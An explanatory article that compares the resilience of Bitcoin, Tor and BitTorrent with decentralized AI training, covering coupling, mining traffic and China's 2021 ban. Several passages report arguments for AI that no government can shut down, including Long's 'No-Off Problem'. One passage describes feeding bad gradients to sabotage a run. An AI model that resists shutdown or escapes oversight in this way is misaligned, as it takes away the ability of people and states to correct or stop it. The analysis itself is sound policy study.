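# Embarrassingly parallel and tightly coupled computing: how far the resilience of Bitcoin, Tor and BitTorrent carries over to distributed AI training

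## The comparison with Bitcoin, Tor and BitTorrent, and what it assumes

Bitcoin, Tor and BitTorrent are networks that run on computers belonging to many different people, with no single server whose loss would end them. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose miners compete to add entries to a shared ledger. Tor passes internet traffic through a chain of volunteer relays, which makes it hard for an observer to tell who is visiting which site. BitTorrent lets people who want the same file fetch pieces of it from one another. States or copyright holders have tried to suppress each of these networks, and all three still work in 2026.

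Training a large AI model also takes many computers. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. At each step, the machines compute a gradient (a list of corrections to the parameters) from a batch of data and apply it. Frontier training, meaning training at the scale of the most compute-intensive models of the day, uses tens of thousands of accelerators (chips for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100) or more, and one company normally controls all of them. Since about 2024, a group of startups has instead tried to train models over the ordinary internet, on machines contributed by many owners. Their founders and backers often cite Bitcoin, Tor and BitTorrent as evidence that AI trained this way would survive a hostile government.

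### The argument

The comparison is older than the AI startups. Napster let users copy songs directly from one another but kept a central index of who had which song. The music industry sued the company, shut the service down and bankrupted it (*Resistant protocols*, 2018). When a correspondent objected that cryptography could not solve political problems, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor replied in *Re: Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (Nakamoto, 2008) that governments could shut down a centrally controlled network like Napster, while Tor and the file-sharing network Gnutella seemed to be surviving. A later survey, *Systematizing Decentralization and Privacy* (2017), groups Bitcoin, Tor and BitTorrent together for the same reason. BitTorrent did without Napster's index, and Bitcoin appeared after the US Department of Justice had closed e-Gold, a centralized online currency.

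Investors have applied the idea to AI. In AVC's *Software That You Can't Shut Down* (2023), the venture capitalist Fred Wilson imagines an AI that teaches children to read and keeps running on a blockchain after a government outlaws it. ClusterAI, a small project, cites BitTorrent and Bitcoin as its inspiration in *Censorship Resistance*. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, the crypto investor Brukhman (2026) presents networks of independent contributors as a third competitor in the AI race, alongside the United States and China.

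Alexander Long of the startup Pluralis Research has made the argument in more detail than any of them. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes that strangers contribute computing power to a shared training run in exchange for part ownership of the model. Long begins by comparing scale. Meta planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which would draw 0.24 gigawatts at full power. Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about seventy times as much. Bitcoin attracted that computing power by paying its participants, so a training protocol that paid equally well might gather more than any company.

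A further claim is that the network would be hard to shut down. A few people can cut the power to an ordinary data centre, but the model in Long's network keeps operating as long as enough nodes (a node is one participant's machine or group of machines) stay online to hold it. To stop it, participants would have to give up their income and withdraw together within a short time, and newcomers would have to turn down the same income. Long considers this "No-Off Problem" the most serious long-term risk of his own programme, since the model that nobody can switch off may turn out to be dangerous. Wilson describes much the same property as a benefit.

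The Bitcoin figure is evidence that payment can draw an enormous amount of electricity into one protocol, but not that the machines could do anything else. Long himself notes that mining involves no floating-point arithmetic, which is what training consists of. The gap also looks different when measured in money instead of electricity. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, values Bitcoin's whole mining infrastructure at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a single gigawatt-scale AI site. The startup Gensyn makes the same electricity comparison in *GPT@home* and then concedes that "not all compute is fungible".

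### The objection

Sceptics start from that concession. In *Why mining pools work in distributed networks but AI training does not*, the mining company Bitdeer, which has an interest in the difference, compares miners to people buying lottery tickets at home, and says that the accelerators in a training run must pass results to one another and synchronize before any of them can take the next step. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, went further in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, judging frontier training across a network of ordinary computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

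Long (2024) answers this objection in *Decentralized Training Looms*, a blog post published a few months before the No-Off paper. Long accepts that existing methods fail over slow links unless modified, but notes that researchers had used modified methods to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200-megabit connections at about half the normal speed. Epoch AI's 2025 review was closer to Long's view on this point, finding that training over the internet is technically feasible even at frontier scale, with some loss of quality, though many of the techniques remain untested at that size.

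But the review also found that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest centralized ones, and in its assessment decentralized developers were unlikely to gather a frontier amount of hardware this decade. Epoch AI's data supports Brukhman's point about speed, since decentralized projects were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, but the gap was still very wide at the end of 2025.

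The governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raise a separate objection in the Transformer article that faster methods would not answer. They argue that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough computing power for a frontier model, even when several locations are combined. A government can monitor every company in a group that small.

### One owner with many sites, or many owners

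Some of the evidence in this dispute concerns companies that already train single models across several of their own data centres, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Journalists and researchers often call this "decentralized" too, as the Transformer article does. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) ask policymakers to distinguish the two terms in the title. They use "distributed" for training on physically distant machines under a central coordinator, for which "multi-site training" is a less ambiguous name. They use "decentralised" for training on machines that a community contributes, with no central coordinating entity.

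Training runs can be sorted by the number of locations and the number of contributing parties. xAI trained Grok 3 by itself in one location. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites but controlled them all. Many contributors in many locations trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect.

Both approaches use the same techniques. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a multi-site scheme in which each data centre computes a gradient on a share of the batch proportional to its capacity. The sites then exchange gradients and update their copies of the model. A network of strangers could use the same method over worse links. The approaches differ in whom a government can order to stop. It can tell OpenAI to stop a run at five sites as easily as at one. GPT-4.5 is therefore good evidence that training can be spread across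 distant sites, but it doesn't show that training can withstand a government's attempt to stop it.

Projects with many contributors may also not be fully decentralized. Kryś and colleagues describe two kinds of centralization that can persist in them. A single server may combine everyone's updates, or a single organization may assign the work and monitor the machines. When they wrote in 2025, no training protocol had eliminated both. An organization in that role is vulnerable in the way Napster's index was.

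### Two meanings of survival

Wilson promised that his AI would keep running as long as someone somewhere maintained the blockchain, and that anyone with internet access could use it. A network can keep running without staying open to everyone. Schneier on Security's *Illegal Content and the Blockchain* describes how this might happen to Bitcoin. In one scenario, several governments force the creation of national versions of the ledger, which must censor unacceptable transactions. In another, a large copyright holder pressures internet providers until miners have to tunnel through Tor, which slows the network badly. Bitcoin would survive in both scenarios, but users in the censoring countries would lose what made it worth having.

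Censorship resistance therefore covers two questions: whether the network keeps working when a state attacks it, and whether people inside that state can keep using it. With AI, training a model is also separate from using the finished one. If the developers publish the parameters, the model survives wherever somebody keeps a copy, and no network has to keep running (although, as Kryś and colleagues note, serving it to many people still takes specialized hardware, mostly in data centres). Long's design gives up this durability, because its contributors' shares are worth something only if nobody can extract the whole model from the network. A state could therefore destroy the model by shutting down enough of the nodes that hold its pieces.

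### How closely the machines depend on one another

Specialists in parallel computing have long classified problems by how much the processors must communicate. Cleve Moler, a co-founder of MathWorks, claims in *The Intel Hypercube, part 2, reposted* (2013) to have invented the phrase "embarrassingly parallel" for jobs so easy to divide that they involved no parallel programming. His example, in a 1986 paper, was a large collection of small matrix problems, each of which fits on one processor, so the processors need not cooperate. In *1989 — The First Year of the Parallel Supercomputer*, Fox (1989) classified 84 scientific applications and found only 12 of them embarrassingly parallel. Another 64 needed regular synchronization but still ran well on many processors at once, on machines whose builders had wired the processors together for the purpose. Work that makes processors depend on each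 other can therefore still be done in parallel, unless the links between them are poor.

SETI@home, which began in 1999, is the standard example of embarrassingly parallel work over poor network links. Its server cut radio telescope recordings into 350-kilobyte pieces and sent them to volunteers' home computers, which searched them for signals from extraterrestrials. A typical computer took about ten hours to process a piece and returned about one kilobyte. The volunteers' machines never contacted one another, and if one dropped out, the server gave its piece to another volunteer. SETI@home's David Anderson wrote in CERN Courier that a task suited to this approach must split into independent parts, and that each part must involve a lot of computation for the data it moves, or the transfer may cost more than doing the work centrally.

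In tightly coupled work each machine must often wait for results from the others before it can go on. Loosely coupled work lies between the two, since its machines exchange results rarely or can tolerate late ones. A simple formula puts all three on one scale. The time for one round of work is

T = C + D/B + L

where C is the computing time, D the amount of data a machine must send or receive, B the bandwidth of its link (data per second) and L the latency, the time one message takes to arrive. The formula assumes that a machine does not compute while it communicates. Where it can do both at once, the round takes only as long as the slower of the two.

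| Work | Computing time | Exchange time | Share of the round spent on the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassingly parallel: one SETI@home piece over a 56-kilobit modem | 10 hours | about 50 seconds | 0.1% |
| Loosely coupled: one round of INTELLECT-1 | 38 minutes | 7 minutes | 16% |
| Tightly coupled: a one-billion-parameter model that synchronizes after every step, over a 1-gigabit link | 1 second (assumed) | 16 seconds | 94% |

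The INTELLECT-1 times come from Epoch AI. The last row uses Gensyn's example, in which each machine must share two gigabytes at every step. The one second of computing is an illustrative assumption, and a slower chip would spend a larger share of its time computing. Inside a data centre, the same exchange would take a hundredth of a second at the 200 gigabytes per second that Long gives for a cluster's internal network.

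INTELLECT-1 also shows that coupling depends partly on the training method. Its nodes worked independently for 100 training steps between exchanges, and each step took about 23 seconds of computing. If they had sent the same seven-minute message after every step, they would have spent 95% of the time communicating. Exchanging less often lowers the quality of the model.

Latency hardly matters in any of these rows, but it can take up most of a step's time when machines hold different parts of one model and must exchange many small messages within the step. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, as Erdil points out, so a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to cover 10,000 kilometres. A thousand sequential exchanges over that distance would add 50 seconds to every step, and extra bandwidth would not shorten this delay.

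### Five properties that may have done the protecting

The survival of Bitcoin, Tor and BitTorrent is a reason to expect the same of decentralized AI only to the extent that AI work shares the properties that protected them. Five properties are plausible candidates: machines that work independently, traffic that is small or can wait, hardware that many people own, results that take little computation to check, and payment for each unit of work.

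Independence limits the damage from each seizure. If police unplug one Bitcoin miner, the others carry on. In conventional training, Gensyn notes, the failure of one accelerator among thousands can halt the run and force the rest to restart from the last saved copy. Independence is not enough by itself, though. SETI@home's volunteer machines worked independently of one another, but a raid on the one Berkeley laboratory that ran its servers would have ended the project.

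Traffic matters because a state can throttle or block links, forcing a network to rely on slow or unreliable ones. Schneier's miners could switch to Tor and still mine, though slowly, because they send so little data. BitTorrent moves a lot of data, but its users can wait hours for a download. Tor's users cannot wait long, but a web page is small. Training that exchanges data at every step copes worst with such links, because the data are large and every machine sits idle until they arrive.

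The more people own suitable hardware, the more owners a government has to act against. Nakamoto relied on this when he argued in 2008 that the many small and medium-sized pools of machines should together outweigh the biggest one. Mining has since become more concentrated, moving from home computers to specialized chips on industrial sites. Alex Thorn of Galaxy Research, whose comments ForkLog reported in April 2026, expects AI to move in the opposite direction. For now, the frontier is closer to Heim and Pilz's picture of a dozen companies. Bitcoin has also survived with fairly concentrated hardware, which suggests that wide ownership may matter less than its advocates suppose.

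A network can accept work from anyone, including people who want to wreck it, if the work is easy to check. Bitcoin miners can verify each other's results almost at once and discard bad ones. SETI@home guarded against cheats by sending each piece to two or three machines, which doubled or tripled the work. In training, a false gradient that goes undetected alters everyone's copy of the model. Long describes how an outsider could use this to make a dangerous run fail, by repeatedly joining it and feeding it bad gradients. He proposes this as an emergency measure that would work only while checking remains imperfect, but a hostile government could do the same to a run that its users value. In Bitcoin, Nakamoto thought, an attacker who overpowered the network could do no more than take back money he had spent.

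Paying for each unit of work attracts many more machines than goodwill does. Long and Gensyn both illustrate this by comparing Bitcoin with Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project that even at its peak had a small fraction of the computing power of a large AI company. A Bitcoin miner who finds a valid block collects the reward regardless of how other miners fare, but a contributor to Long's network holds a share in a model that is worth little until the training run succeeds. A government may therefore be able to drive contributors away by making success look doubtful, without seizing anything. Payment does not explain why all the older networks have survived, because Tor's relays are run largely by volunteers and BitTorrent's users do not pay one another. Of these networks, only Bitcoin comes close to having all five properties, and it is weakest on the ownership of its hardware.

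## Why bitcoin miners hardly need to communicate

Bitcoin miners can work independently because of the puzzle they solve. About every ten minutes, one miner adds a block (a batch of transactions, often thousands) to the shared ledger and collects newly created bitcoins plus users' fees. To add a block, the miner must first find a number that only an enormous amount of guessing will turn up, a requirement called proof of work. This makes the ledger hard to falsify, because anyone who changes an old block must redo the guessing for that block and every later one while honest miners keep adding more.

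### How the search works

The search uses only the block's header, an 80-byte summary of the block. *Block Header*, a glossary entry from D-Central, a Canadian seller of mining machines, lists the header's six fields.

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4 | The rules the block follows |
| Previous block's hash | 32 | A link to the ledger so far |
| Merkle root | 32 | A fingerprint of all the transactions in the block |
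| Time | 4 | Roughly when the miner made the block |
| Target | 4 | The threshold for a valid result, in compressed form |
| Nonce | 4 | A number the miner can set freely |

A mining machine runs the header through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit number, then runs the output through it again. If the final number, the hash, is no larger than the target, the block is valid. Otherwise the machine changes the nonce and tries again. The *CBlockHeader Class Reference*, part of the documentation for Bitcoin Core, the most widely used Bitcoin software, describes the job as a scan through nonce values.

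Nobody knows a better method than guessing, since changing a single bit of the header changes the hash unpredictably. If T is the target, then according to the *Bitcoin Developer Reference* the chance that one try succeeds is

p = T / 2^256

and a miner needs 1/p tries on average. Checking somebody else's answer takes a single try. Miners usually express the target as a "difficulty". The easiest target the network allows counts as difficulty 1, and from the value given in *Block Chain*, a page of Bitcoin's developer documentation, it works out at about 4.3 billion tries. In November 2026 the difficulty stood at 134.82 trillion, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining difficulty falls 9.13% to 134.8 trillion* (2026). One block therefore took about 580 sextillion tries (5.8 × 10^23).

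Every try has the same chance of success, however many have failed before it. A machine that has searched for a year is no closer to finding a block than one just switched on. Unplugging a machine therefore loses no progress and leaves no unfinished work for another machine to take over. One miner's failed tries don't help the others, so miners have no intermediate results to share. Two equal machines search twice as fast as one, whether they stand in the same rack or on different continents.

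Miners only have to avoid trying the same header twice, and they do so almost automatically. Each block contains a transaction that pays the reward to its miner. Different miners write different addresses into it, so their Merkle roots and headers differ. The nonce has only 4.3 billion possible values, and a recent machine making 200 trillion tries a second runs through them in about 20 microseconds. The machine then advances a second counter inside the reward transaction, which changes the Merkle root and lets it try every nonce again without asking anyone for more work.

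### What a miner sends and receives

At the November 2026 difficulty, a machine of that speed working alone would find a block about once every 92 years. Most miners therefore join a pool, which combines the tries of many machines and divides the rewards. The pool collects the transactions, assembles the block and sends each member a template to work on. Under Stratum, the protocol that most pools adopted, the template can be smaller than 200 bytes, according to Bitcoin Optech, which publishes technical material on Bitcoin. Bitcoin Wiki's *Stratum mining protocol* explains that the pool also gives every connection its own string to put in the reward transaction, so members never repeat one another's tries.

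The machine sends back "shares", which are hashes that miss the network's target but meet a much easier one that the pool has chosen. Shares add nothing to the ledger, but the pool uses them to estimate how much work each member is doing and pays accordingly.

A rough estimate of the traffic follows from the size of these messages. Stratum V2's *SV2 in Detail*, which promotes a newer version of the protocol, puts the average message at about 100 bytes in the original version and 48 bytes in the new one. Suppose that a pool sends a new template every 30 seconds, and that the machine submits a share every five seconds and gets a reply each time. Over an hour, the original protocol then carries

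(120 × 200) + (720 × 2 × 100) = 168,000 bytes

That is less than 1% of what a 56-kilobit modem could carry. Real templates can be several times longer, because they include extra hashes from which the machine recomputes the Merkle root, but the modem could still carry the traffic if every message were ten times as large. In Gensyn's example, each machine shares two gigabytes at every training step, which is as much data as about 16 months of this mining traffic.

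Most of the 168,000 bytes are used to work out payment. A pool can reduce them by asking for rarer shares, and the search itself needs little more than news of each new block, about six short messages an hour. Stratum V2's *Discussion* suggests that the bandwidth saved by its smaller messages could be used to send shares more often, which would measure each machine's output more precisely. Bandwidth evidently doesn't limit miners. Ten thousand machines at one site would need less than four megabits per second in total, and many sites reduce that further with a proxy, a local server that takes one stream of work from the pool and splits it among the machines.

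The pool handles the transactions themselves, which add up to a megabyte or two per block, using its own copy of the Bitcoin software. It therefore chooses which transactions go into a block. It also sees the internet address from which each member connects.

### The coupling that remains

Miners depend on one another only for news of new blocks. Each header contains the hash of the previous block, so when one miner finds a new block, the others must switch to a header that builds on it. Until a miner learns of the new block, it keeps searching for a successor to the old one, and that work is almost certainly wasted.

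The waste is easy to calculate. Blocks arrive at random, on average one every 600 seconds. If news takes d seconds to reach a miner, the miner is working on an outdated block at any given moment if someone else found a block in the last d seconds. The chance of that is

1 − e^(−d/600)

For a delay of two seconds, it comes to 0.33%. Decker and Wattenhofer, in *Information Propagation in the Bitcoin Network*, used measurements from 2013 to test whether the slow spread of new blocks was the main cause of forks, in which two miners extend the same block and the ledger briefly splits. At that time, news of a new block reached half of the network's computers within 6.5 seconds, but the slow ones raised the average to 12.6 seconds. By 2022, changes to how the software relays blocks had helped cut the median to roughly half a second.

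| Delay | Wasted share of work |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds (median, 2022) | 0.08% |
| 2 seconds | 0.33% |
| 6.5 seconds (median, 2013) | 1.1% |
| 12.6 seconds (average, 2013) | 2.1% |
| 60 seconds | 9.5% |

The last row is for a miner whom censorship has forced onto a very bad link. It would lose work in sending blocks as well as receiving them, because its own blocks would also take a minute to get out and a rival's block might spread first. It would still keep about four-fifths of its normal output. Losing the other fifth could be ruinous in a business with thin margins, but the other miners would hardly notice, since none of them waits for the slow one.

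Delays in spreading new blocks also give large pools a small advantage. A pool with 30% of the network's computing power learns of its own blocks at once, so delays waste its work only when the other 70% find a block. At the 2013 average delay, it would have wasted about 1.5% of its work, compared with 2.1% for a small miner. Faster relaying in recent years has greatly weakened this pressure towards concentration.

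### The difficulty adjustment

When many miners leave, blocks arrive more slowly, and the Bitcoin software corrects for this. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, each computer that keeps the ledger applies the same rule:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks / time the blocks actually took)

The rule limits any single change to a factor of four. The times come from the headers, which every such computer already has, so they all reach the same answer without a vote or extra messages.

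If 38% of the computing power disappears overnight, just after an adjustment, blocks take about 16 minutes instead of ten, and the 2,016 blocks until the next adjustment last nearly 23 days. The difficulty then drops by 38%, and blocks return to their ten-minute pace with fewer machines. After a loss of 90%, blocks would take 100 minutes each and the next adjustment would be 20 weeks away. Because of the limit, that adjustment would only shorten the interval to 25 minutes.

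Bitcoin can lose a third of its machines and still deliver the same service because it doesn't need any particular amount of guessing. Few other computing projects could do this. Fewer guesses make the ledger cheaper to attack, but transactions go through as usual. In AI training, the computation produces the model, so a run that lost 38% of its machines would need about 61% more time to do the same amount of computation, even if the remaining machines kept working perfectly.

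### China's ban in 2021

In June 2021 the Chinese government ordered bitcoin miners to stop. China had hosted more mining than any other country, but its share was already falling. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, put it at 75.5% of the world total in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. His figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which located miners by the IP addresses from which they connected to a few cooperating pools.

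The hash rate, the number of tries per second by all miners together, fell at once. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, puts the June drop at 38%, roughly the share he attributes to China just before the crackdown, and infers that Chinese miners stopped more or less simultaneously. On 3 July the software cut the difficulty by about 28%, the largest single cut up to then. A cut of that size means blocks had been taking about 14 minutes on average, and afterwards they returned to close to the normal pace. The ledger kept growing throughout, though more slowly for a few weeks.

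The hash rate took about six months to recover. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), it hit bottom on 27 June 2021 at 57 exahashes per second (EH/s, billions of billions of tries per second). By 21 December it was back near its level before the ban, at 194 EH/s, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s.

The June figure probably overstates the damage, because it is about 70% below the December one, far more than China's share could explain. Analysts infer the hash rate from how quickly blocks arrive, and on a day with few blocks, luck alone can shift the count by a tenth or more. The same centre's country figures imply an average of about 120 EH/s for June as a whole.

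### What left China and what stayed

Rauchs reported that the hash rate had recovered by 20% over July and August, and he took this as a sign that owners had redeployed some Chinese machines overseas. The American share of mining rose from 16.8% at the end of April to 35.4% at the end of August. Part of that increase came from China dropping out, which raised every other country's share. But American mining also grew in absolute terms, from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s the following January. The Cambridge centre suggests that cheap electricity, available sites and friendly state laws may all have attracted miners. Kazakhstan gained too, until its miners had to stop for a time because of power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown, which halts even work that needs so little bandwidth.

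Before the ban, many Chinese miners already moved their machines every year from the coal-fired north-west to Sichuan, where the rainy season made hydroelectric power cheap. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%. Mining machines can start work again soon after they arrive because they need only electricity and a low-bandwidth internet connection.

Other Chinese miners stayed. The table shows the official disappearance of Chinese mining, its sudden return, and two more recent estimates from Hashrate Index, the data service of the American mining company Luxor. The network totals for 2021, 2022 and 2025 are calculated from the published country figures.

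| Period | Whole network (EH/s) | China's share | China (EH/s) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 121 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 137 | 22.3% | 30 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 188 | 21.1% | 40 | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | about 1,030 | 14.1% | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 940 | 12.2% | 115 | Hashrate Index |

The Cambridge centre points out that nobody could have built 30 EH/s of hidden mining capacity in one month. According to the centre, many miners never stopped, but in July and August used foreign proxies or virtual private networks to appear to be elsewhere. As they grew more confident, they went back to Chinese proxies, which are faster and so waste less work.

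The centre's own numbers support this. By its estimates, China gained 30 EH/s between August and September, but the whole network grew by only 16 EH/s. Unless other countries lost about 14 EH/s in the same month, at least that much of the "new" Chinese mining was already running in August but attributed to other countries. Ireland and Germany together accounted for 9% of the August map, or 11 EH/s, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either country. So the ban probably never reduced Chinese mining to zero, though it did remove a great deal of it, since the hash rate did fall.

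The zero could also have been wrong because of the limited sample. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* states that the sample covered only 32% to 38% of the network and came largely from pools once headquartered in China. Miners who moved to other pools to avoid attention would have dropped out of it.

Those who stayed relied on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. Four years later, some were apparently expanding. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported that industry sources had seen brokers ship notable batches of machines to mines in Xinjiang during 2025, though it had no public data on where in China the mining took place.

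The Cambridge map ends in January 2022, so later figures for China come from a different method. Hashrate Index combines pool data with machine sales and the spread of mining software, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Some of the apparent drop from 21% to 14% may therefore come from the change of method. A newer Cambridge survey of 49 mining firms cannot be used to check this because it contains no data on China, as CoinGeek noted.

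In the Hashrate Index series, the decline is recent. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) estimated Chinese mining at 145 EH/s in October 2025. By mid-2026 the estimate had fallen by about a fifth, to 115 EH/s, while the world total fell by less than a tenth. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, attributes the Chinese losses over the past year to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang. The estimates fluctuate, however, and the same series put China at only 125 EH/s in mid-2025.

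Even so, China ranked third in the world five years after it banned mining. Because machines have become much more efficient, its covert miners in 2026 had almost as much computing power as the entire Bitcoin network had in August 2021.

China's ban is good evidence that Bitcoin can survive the loss of its largest host country. It is weaker evidence that Bitcoin could survive many governments banning mining at once, because Chinese miners could ship their machines to places where mining was welcome. If the United States and Kazakhstan had also banned mining that month, the difficulty would still have adjusted, but many of those machines would have had nowhere to go.

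### The decline of 2025 and 2026

The next large fall in the hash rate, in 2025–26, was unrelated to any ban. Difficulty fell by about a fifth, from a record of almost 156 trillion in late October 2025 to 126.23 trillion by late July 2026 (ChinaTechNews, *Bitcoin mining capitulation*, 2026). Since difficulty fixes the average number of tries per block, these figures correspond to about 1,120 and 900 EH/s. This is in line with Hashrate Index's monthly average, which fell from about 1,066 EH/s at the start of 2026 to 940 EH/s in mid-2026.

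Philpot mainly blames prices. Bitcoin fell from $126,000 in October 2025 to the low $60,000s in mid-2026, and mining revenue per unit of computing power fell close to its lowest level on record. Operators with old machines or expensive electricity then lost money by mining and switched off. In April, according to ForkLog, Hashrate Index reported that 252 EH/s of outdated machines had gone offline. That is four times the net fall of the previous quarter, so newer machines had probably replaced most of the lost computing power.

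The industry also cites AI data centres as a cause. Miners own sites with large power connections that AI companies would otherwise wait years for. Philpot counts more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing among listed mining companies. Core Scientific, one of the largest, plans to stop mining by the end of 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality*, and its revenue from hosting other companies' computers rose from $15 million to $215 million in a year. Luxor sells services to miners and has an interest in how the industry appears, but company announcements like Core Scientific's also support this explanation.

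It is harder to say how much of the decline is due to AI and how much to the price. In Bitcoin We Trust's *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power* cites Hashrate Index's October estimate that American mining fell from 389 to 335 EH/s in a year, and warns that margins, outages and deliberate power-downs could each account for part of the fall. On these estimates, the United States, which has no national ban on mining, lost more computing power than China did while enforcing its ban, and accounted for well over half of the worldwide fall.

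Politics did affect mining in a few places. Iran's hash rate fell from about 9 to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes on military and energy sites in February 2026 left the grid under emergency management. Iran had less than 1% of the network's hash rate just before the strikes, and the difficulty adjustment compensated for the loss. Venezuela renewed its ban on mining in May, but Hashrate Index estimates that mining there increased, most likely because the state does most of it.

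The AI companies take over the sites and power connections but not the machines, because mining chips can only mine. The displaced machines are for sale, and some end up with smaller miners. Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) cites an estimate that listed companies' hash rate had dropped by 23%, yet the whole network had climbed back above 1,000 EH/s in October. One firm was offering used machines that buyers could run at hosting sites in Paraguay and Texas. Exame cautions that nobody knows how many of the machines on sale came from the listed companies, or how many are mining again.

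The recovery was brief. Later in the autumn, with the price still weak, the software cut the difficulty by 9.13%, to the 134.82 trillion that CoinLab reported. By then, CryptoPotato noted, mining had gone more than a year without a new difficulty record, the longest such stretch in Bitcoin's history, surpassing the one after the Chinese ban. The ban had caused a much deeper fall, but the miners it drove out could mine profitably elsewhere once they found electricity. In 2026 mining was legal in most places, but many machines were not worth running. CryptoPotato also cites a longer-term reason from the economist Saifedean Ammous. The number of new bitcoins per block halves about every four years, so the price has to rise by almost 19% a year to keep that part of miners' income level.

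## How Tor and BitTorrent divide their traffic

Bitcoin is a poor guide to networks that move a lot of data, because its miners send almost no data. Tor and BitTorrent exist to move data. BitTorrent is the better test of the sceptics' objection, since it has carried large files over home connections for more than two decades. Tor carries far less, but several governments have tried hard to block it.

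### Tor's circuits

Tor connects a user to a website through a circuit, a chain of usually three volunteer relays. Each relay can identify only its neighbours in the chain (Dejaeghere, Goffaux and colleagues, 2026, *Sociotechnical Aspects of Tor Relay Rejection*). The entry relay, called the guard, receives the user's internet address, and the exit relay connects to the website. The middle relay separates them, so neither can identify both the user and the website.

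The user's software, the client, picks the relays and builds the circuit one link at a time, sending each request for a new link to the last relay in the circuit. It never picks two relays that declare the same operator for the same circuit, and it favours relays with more bandwidth. Before sending data, the client adds one layer of encryption for each relay, and each relay removes its own layer.

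Tor sends data in cells, which are 514 bytes long in the current specification from the Tor Project, the non-profit that develops the software. If a message is too short to fill a cell, the sender fills the rest with zeros so that all cells look alike from outside. A two-megabyte web page takes about 4,000 cells.

A page loading over Tor has to wait for three particular machines, so each circuit is tightly coupled on a very small scale, but different circuits are independent of one another. Circuits are also short-lived, since the client usually replaces them every ten minutes, according to *RECTor* (2025).

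### Traffic per user

In early December 2026, Tor had 10,322 relays with a combined capacity of 1,338 gigabits per second, according to the *Tor Network Health Dashboard* from Nothing to Hide, an organization that runs relays itself. The Tor Project's *Tor Metrics* estimates user numbers from how often clients request the list of relays. Its country table lists 1.37 million direct users a day in the United States, 20.62% of the total, which implies about 6.64 million worldwide. About 193,000 more connect through bridges, which are relays that Tor leaves off its public list.

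Two corrections turn capacity into traffic per user. Relays do not run at full capacity all day. A contributor to *Best bandwidth setup for exit node*, an old thread on the mailing list for relay operators, put the share in use at about half. Each byte also passes through three relays and so uses up capacity three times. The average is then

1,338 gigabits per second × 0.5 ÷ 3 ÷ 6.83 million users ≈ 33 kilobits per second

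which is about 350 megabytes per user per day. A 56-kilobit modem could carry it if users spread their browsing evenly over the day. The estimate is rough. Nothing to Hide adds incoming and outgoing traffic together when it reports on its own relays, and if the capacity figure does the same, the average is half as large. Even with every relay running flat out, it could not exceed about 65 kilobits per second.

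In its *relays requirements*, the Tor Project asks for at least 10 megabits per second and 100 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a month. A relay at the minimum speed can carry the average traffic of about 300 users, although the minimum monthly traffic would cover only nine or ten of them. People with slower connections can run a bridge on one megabit per second. About 67,000 relays at the minimum speed could carry everything Tor carries now, so the network could in principle run on ordinary broadband.

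In Gensyn's example, each machine shares two gigabytes at every step. An average Tor user takes almost six days to move that much data, and a relay at the minimum speed would need 27 minutes to pass it on once.

### What the loss of a relay costs

When a relay disappears, the circuits that run through it break. The clients build new ones from the remaining relays, and their users may have to reload a page or restart a download. Everyone else's traffic continues, and no relay holds anything that the network needs later.

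The number of broken circuits follows from how clients choose. If relays with a share s of the selection weight (roughly, their share of the bandwidth) vanish at the same moment, and clients fill each of the three positions in the same proportions, then the share of circuits that break is

1 − (1 − s)³

The shares below come from the dashboard. An autonomous system is a block of the internet managed by one organization, such as the hosting company OVH.

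| Relays lost | Share of selection weight | Circuits that break |
|---|---|---|
| One average relay | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| All relays at OVH | 13.0% | 34% |
| All relays in Germany | 31.5% | 68% |
| All relays in the three largest autonomous systems | 33.6% | 71% |
| All relays in the European Union | 75.8% | 99% |

If Tor lost its German relays, most users would notice an interruption, but the remaining relays would have about two-thirds of today's capacity, and the network uses only about half. If it lost all its relays in the European Union, the rest could carry less than half of today's traffic. Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment restores normal service after a loss like that, while Tor would stay slow until volunteers added relays.

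Relays come and go all the time. More than half of those on the dashboard were less than a year old, although some may be older machines that their operators had set up again. Operators earn nothing, and some pay little attention to their relays. One of the 26 operators Dejaeghere and colleagues interviewed admitted forgetting about their relays unless reminded.

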